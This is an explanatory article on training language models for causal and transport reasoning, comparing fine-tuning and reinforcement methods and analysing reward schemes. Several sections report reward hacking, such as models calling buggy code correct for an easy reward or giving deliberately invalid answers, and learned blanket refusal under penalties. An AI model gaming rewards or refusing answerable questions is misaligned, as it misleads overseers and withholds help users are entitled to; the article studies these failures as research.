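| Supervised fine-tuning | Worked solutions | 70.2% | 54.4% |
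| DPO | Pairs of better and worse solutions | 52.4% | 55.3% |
| KTO | Solutions labeled good or bad | 57.4% | 56.6% |
| PPO | Scores for its own answers, compared with a second network's prediction | 92.1% | 78.2% |
| GRPO | Scores for its own answers, compared with the group's average | 93.5% | 86.5% |

OpenAI's o3, which had no training on these questions, scored 55.4% on CaLM. The two methods that scored the model's own answers did far better than the three that used fixed examples. Those two methods also gave the model more practice, since it could attempt each of the 3,500 questions several times.

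The comparison with o3 favors the trained model because the researchers built its training questions by the same procedure as the benchmark's, and answers had to match the key exactly, to four decimal places. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored only 6% overall and almost zero on questions about average effects, where the untrained 14-billion-parameter model scored 59%. Qwen3-235B's low scores look more like trouble with the required format than a lack of causal understanding.

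The answer key may also be faulty. In the paper's main example, 43.58% of people with low traffic congestion have a high value of another variable, compared with 5.11% of those with high congestion. The question is whether the low-congestion group would have been more likely to have a high value if their congestion had been high. The key's answer is "yes", with a difference of 0.3847, but the probability would have fallen by that amount. If other questions of this type have the same fault, training taught the model to reproduce it. No untrained model scored above 32% on this task, and the GRPO model scored 90%.

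The gains were smaller on other causal benchmarks. The GRPO model's score rose from 57.7% to 71.9% on CLadder, from 43.3% to 47.2% on CLEAR, and from 80.3% to 80.5% on CausalProbe-E.

The last column of the table comes closest to testing scope. Chen and colleagues removed two necessary facts from each question and told the model to output a fixed code if the conditions were insufficient. The GRPO model did so 86.5% of the time, which is encouraging because its training questions all had answers. But every question in this set is missing necessary facts, so a model that always refused would score 100%. The other test sets don't offer the code, so they don't measure how often the model would refuse a question that has an answer.

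The missing facts were also numbers needed for the calculation. If the Brin question left out the reason for the 70%, a model would still have all the numbers needed to calculate 14.

### What carries over to new questions

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, studied when such training works on new kinds of question. They used three Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each question supplied a complete causal diagram of ten variables, with all the probabilities. Some questions concerned what an observation implies, some the result of an intervention, and some a counterfactual. The reward was

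0.8 × (1 if the answer is within 0.01 of the correct one, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × format score

The researchers trained each model on one kind of question (about observations, interventions or counterfactuals) and tested it on all three. For the two larger models, reinforcement learning gave better results than supervised fine-tuning except when the training and test questions were both counterfactual. The smallest model did better with supervised fine-tuning when tested on the kind it was trained on.

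In this comparison, the supervised models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. On questions about observations and interventions, the 32-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned did better with reasoning than the fine-tuned version did without it. Much of the advantage therefore came from reasoning.

Lu and colleagues attribute the failures to the models' lack of initial competence. Before training, the smallest model attempted the calculations but rarely succeeded. Afterward, it often gave an answer without calculating anything. None of the models seemed to attempt the standard method for counterfactuals, and explaining it in the prompt made little difference. This is expected with GRPO, which can reinforce a good solution only if the model sometimes produces one.

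Astorga and colleagues had more success with the 3-billion-parameter model by starting with easier problems. They trained it using causal simulators, which are computer programs, and increased the simulators' size from two variables to eight. The model attempted each question, a program discarded the wrong solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the rest. Increasing the size gradually worked better than using only the smallest or only the largest simulators, even with the same number of questions.

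The training used code with meaningless variable names. These are the results on new systems:

| Model | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The skill only partly carried over to medical names, and a slightly larger, newer model did better on them without the training. The trained model also improved on medical systems described in ordinary language, and further training on ordinary language helped more.

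These simulators don't teach scope, because the question includes all the mechanisms and the model never has to judge whether they are the same elsewhere. One scoring rule would even encourage overreach, because when the facts allow several counterfactual outcomes, the program accepts any one of them. A model could be marked correct for answering "10 points" to the version of the Brin question whose correct answer is a range from 0 to 14.

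### A reward for each verdict

To add transport to such training, a developer would need a reward for each of the four verdicts. One possible scheme for the Brin questions is:

| Correct verdict | What earns 1 point |
|---|---|
| Carries over unchanged | 10 points, with no reweighting |
| Carries over after adjustment | 14 points, reweighted by strain |
| Only a range | Both ends of the range, 0 and 14 points |
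| Not determined | The missing facts: how common strain C is and how the drug affects it |

The reward depends on the details because a model could guess the verdict. Searching the answer for keywords wouldn't be enough. In the CAUSALVERIFY tests, Zhang and colleagues found that a keyword score for the stated direction of an effect was a poor guide to whether the analysis had recovered the effect. For the last verdict, a stricter program could require the answer to include two causal models that fit the stated facts but give different effects, then run both to check.

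Training results also support mixing realistic and meaningless names. When Chen and colleagues trained only on realistic names, their GRPO model scored 53% on questions that didn't name the task, compared with about 91% after training on a mixture.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show in *Honesty Is a Race* why training shouldn't reward any verdict without checking it. They asked models whether a Python function was correct. "Correct" always earned a reward of b, even if the function had a bug. "Buggy" earned r, but only if the model supplied an input on which the function failed. If the model finds such an input with probability p, looking for bugs has a higher expected reward than answering "correct" when p × r is greater than b. Models ended up calling nearly every buggy program correct in training runs well below that threshold, but in none above it.

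The same arithmetic applies to scope. Suppose a developer uses real cases without an answer key and gives a reward of 0.5 for every "not determined" and 1 for a number that a later trial confirms. A model whose numbers are right 40% of the time would get more reward by answering "not determined". Raising the reward for numbers could instead lead the model to give them when it should answer "not determined". When Bottman and Oblomkov set p × r to three times b, their two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

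### How a penalty can teach refusal

A developer worried about overreach might penalize wrong answers. On the earlier test, with 25 questions for each of the four verdicts, a correct answer could earn 1 point and a wrong one lose λ, while "not determined" would earn 0 when the facts support an answer. Suppose a model gets 60% of each group right when it tries, can't tell which of its answers are wrong, and never says "not determined" when the facts support an answer. It scores 60 − 40λ. If it instead says "not determined" every time, it scores 25, provided the program doesn't require it to name the missing facts.

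| Penalty λ | Trying every question | Always "not determined" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 25 |
| 1 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | −20 | 25 |

Constant refusal is the better policy once λ exceeds 0.875, even though the model is right more than half the time. Requiring each refusal to name the missing facts would reduce the constant refuser's total to 0, so constant refusal would no longer be the better policy at λ = 1, but it still would be at λ = 2. Penalizing unjustified refusals would also fix this. With a penalty of 1 for each, constant refusal would earn 25 − 75 = −50.

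If a model can tell which answers are likely to be right and refusing earns 0, it should answer when its chance of being right, p, exceeds λ / (1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of 4 sets this threshold at 80%. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the common scheme of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer sets it at 50% for every question, and proposes a larger reward for refusing questions that the model usually gets wrong. That might reduce false answers, but it would teach the wrong lesson about scope, because a difficult transport question can still have a definite answer.

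Training may also fail to find the best policy. Suppose a model answers half of the questions with a 95% success rate and the other half with a 20% success rate. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and a refusal earns 0, then answering everything loses an average of 1.125 points per question, and refusing everything earns 0. The best policy is to answer only the easier half, which earns an average of 0.375 points per question.

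In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a mixture of this kind on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using general-knowledge questions. Within ten training steps, the typical probability that the model would answer an easy question fell from 100% to below 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of these questions right. When they removed the rewards for the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

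Training on the hard questions had weakened the model's general tendency to answer. Once it refused nearly everything, it had little chance to learn that answering was worthwhile. The usual safeguard, a term that keeps the model close to its original behavior, weakened at the same time. Developers could easily miss the problem because the average reward rises toward zero as the model stops answering. A larger model recovered, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

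The training algorithm can also change the effective penalty, λ. GRPO usually divides by the spread of rewards within each group, and Che and colleagues show that when answers are rare, this effectively resets λ to 1. A penalty of 4.5 should make a model answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right, but training would then teach it to answer whenever that likelihood is above 50%.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

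Another approach is to have the model answer every question and report its confidence. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses this reward, which Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, restate:

reward = C − (q − C)²

Here C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the chance of being right is p, the model does best by reporting q = p, which earns p² on average. It therefore gains from both accuracy and honesty about its confidence.

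The squared penalty matters because a logarithmic one can teach a model to stop trying to answer. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence would lose about 0.31 per question. It could avoid the loss by giving a deliberately invalid answer with zero confidence. In an experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model learned to do this on nearly every question. With the squared penalty, the model kept trying and got 34.4% right, with well-calibrated confidence.

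Che and colleagues recommend a similar reward with more weight on correctness, because p² hardly changes when p is close to zero. The system withholds low-confidence answers only after training. In their experiments, this approach avoided the collapse into refusal. But they read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so the results don't show that a model would state it equally well in words.

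Puri and colleagues extend the method to several answers, each with its own confidence. Given a patient's symptoms, one model listed tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. This format could suit transport questions whose facts leave several answers open. But on the diagnosis test, the accuracy of the top answer fell from 55% to 43%, while the average share of correct answers in a set of three rose from 65% to 77%.

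### Confidence is not scope

A calibrated model can still misjudge scope. It may be almost certain, and correct, that the invented drug's trial found a benefit of 8.4 points, but wrongly assume that the figure holds for the health service. A larger trial would justify more confidence in the figure, but it wouldn't make the figure apply to an older population.

Calibration rewards can even hide the problem. Suppose a question gives two possible reasons for Brin's higher figure, that strain A is more common or that the test is faulty, without identifying the right one. The answer is 14 if the reason is the strain and 10 if it is the test. If the strain is the reason in 70% of the training questions, and the answer key follows the hidden causal model, the language model maximizes its expected reward by answering "14, with 70% confidence".

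That response is perfectly calibrated, but the 70% comes from the program that generated the questions and isn't evidence about a real town. If the system withheld answers below 80% confidence, the user would get no answer and wouldn't learn that checking the test would settle the matter. The answer key therefore has to be what the stated facts support, here "10 or 14", which the model can give with nearly full confidence.

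### Training on scientific papers

A simpler idea is to fine-tune a model on scientific papers and hope that it learns to be as cautious as they are. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) compared seven models fine-tuned this way with the general models they were based on. They asked each model for paragraphs on 2,500 scientific concepts, with supporting references.

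The scientific models did slightly worse overall. Their median score for factual support was 0.632, compared with 0.667 for the general models, and fewer of their references were real. Their wording was more assertive, but they assigned lower probability to the words they produced. The effects were mostly small and varied between pairs. The models also differed in training data and method, so the study can't show which part of the training was responsible.

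The evidence on overclaiming is particularly weak. Abu Ahmad and colleagues define it as overstating the scope, exclusivity or certainty of a claim, but they found no measure designed to detect it. They instead used assertive wording and the probability the model assigned to its own words. Neither measures scope, and a claim can leave out the study population without sounding more assertive.

The median difference in assertiveness was 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers didn't compare either measure with human judgments of overclaiming. They did check the measures of factual support against human judgments, and the better one agreed only modestly with people (kappa of 0.27), who agreed little more with one another (0.30). The study gives no reason to expect that training on papers teaches models about scope, but it also doesn't establish that such training increases overclaiming.

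### Giving the model a solver

A developer could also have the model draw a selection diagram and let a program running the sID algorithm find the transport formula. But if the model mistakenly blames Brin's test, the program will return 10 points, which follows from the diagram but is wrong for Brin.

A solver is most useful when the question states the diagram, as CauGym's questions do. Chen and colleagues used existing software to find the variables to adjust for. About half of the GRPO model's remaining errors on CaLM were in choosing those variables, most of the others were in applying the formula, and none were in arithmetic. Software could prevent nearly all of these errors without any training if the model copied the diagram correctly and specified the right effect.

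Ordinary code offers less protection because the model still has to choose the analysis. In CausalPitfalls, code hardly improved scores on the question about a drug's effect at a given age.

Developers could therefore combine training with solvers by training the model to draw the diagram. The diagrams of generated stories are known, so a program can reward the model for each selection node it places correctly. The results of Lu and colleagues and of Astorga and colleagues suggest starting with stories simple enough for the model to get some right. Real evidence has no known diagram to compare with, so a person has to check the model's. A doctor in Brin could at least see that the 14 points depend on the test being accurate, and have the laboratory retest some samples.
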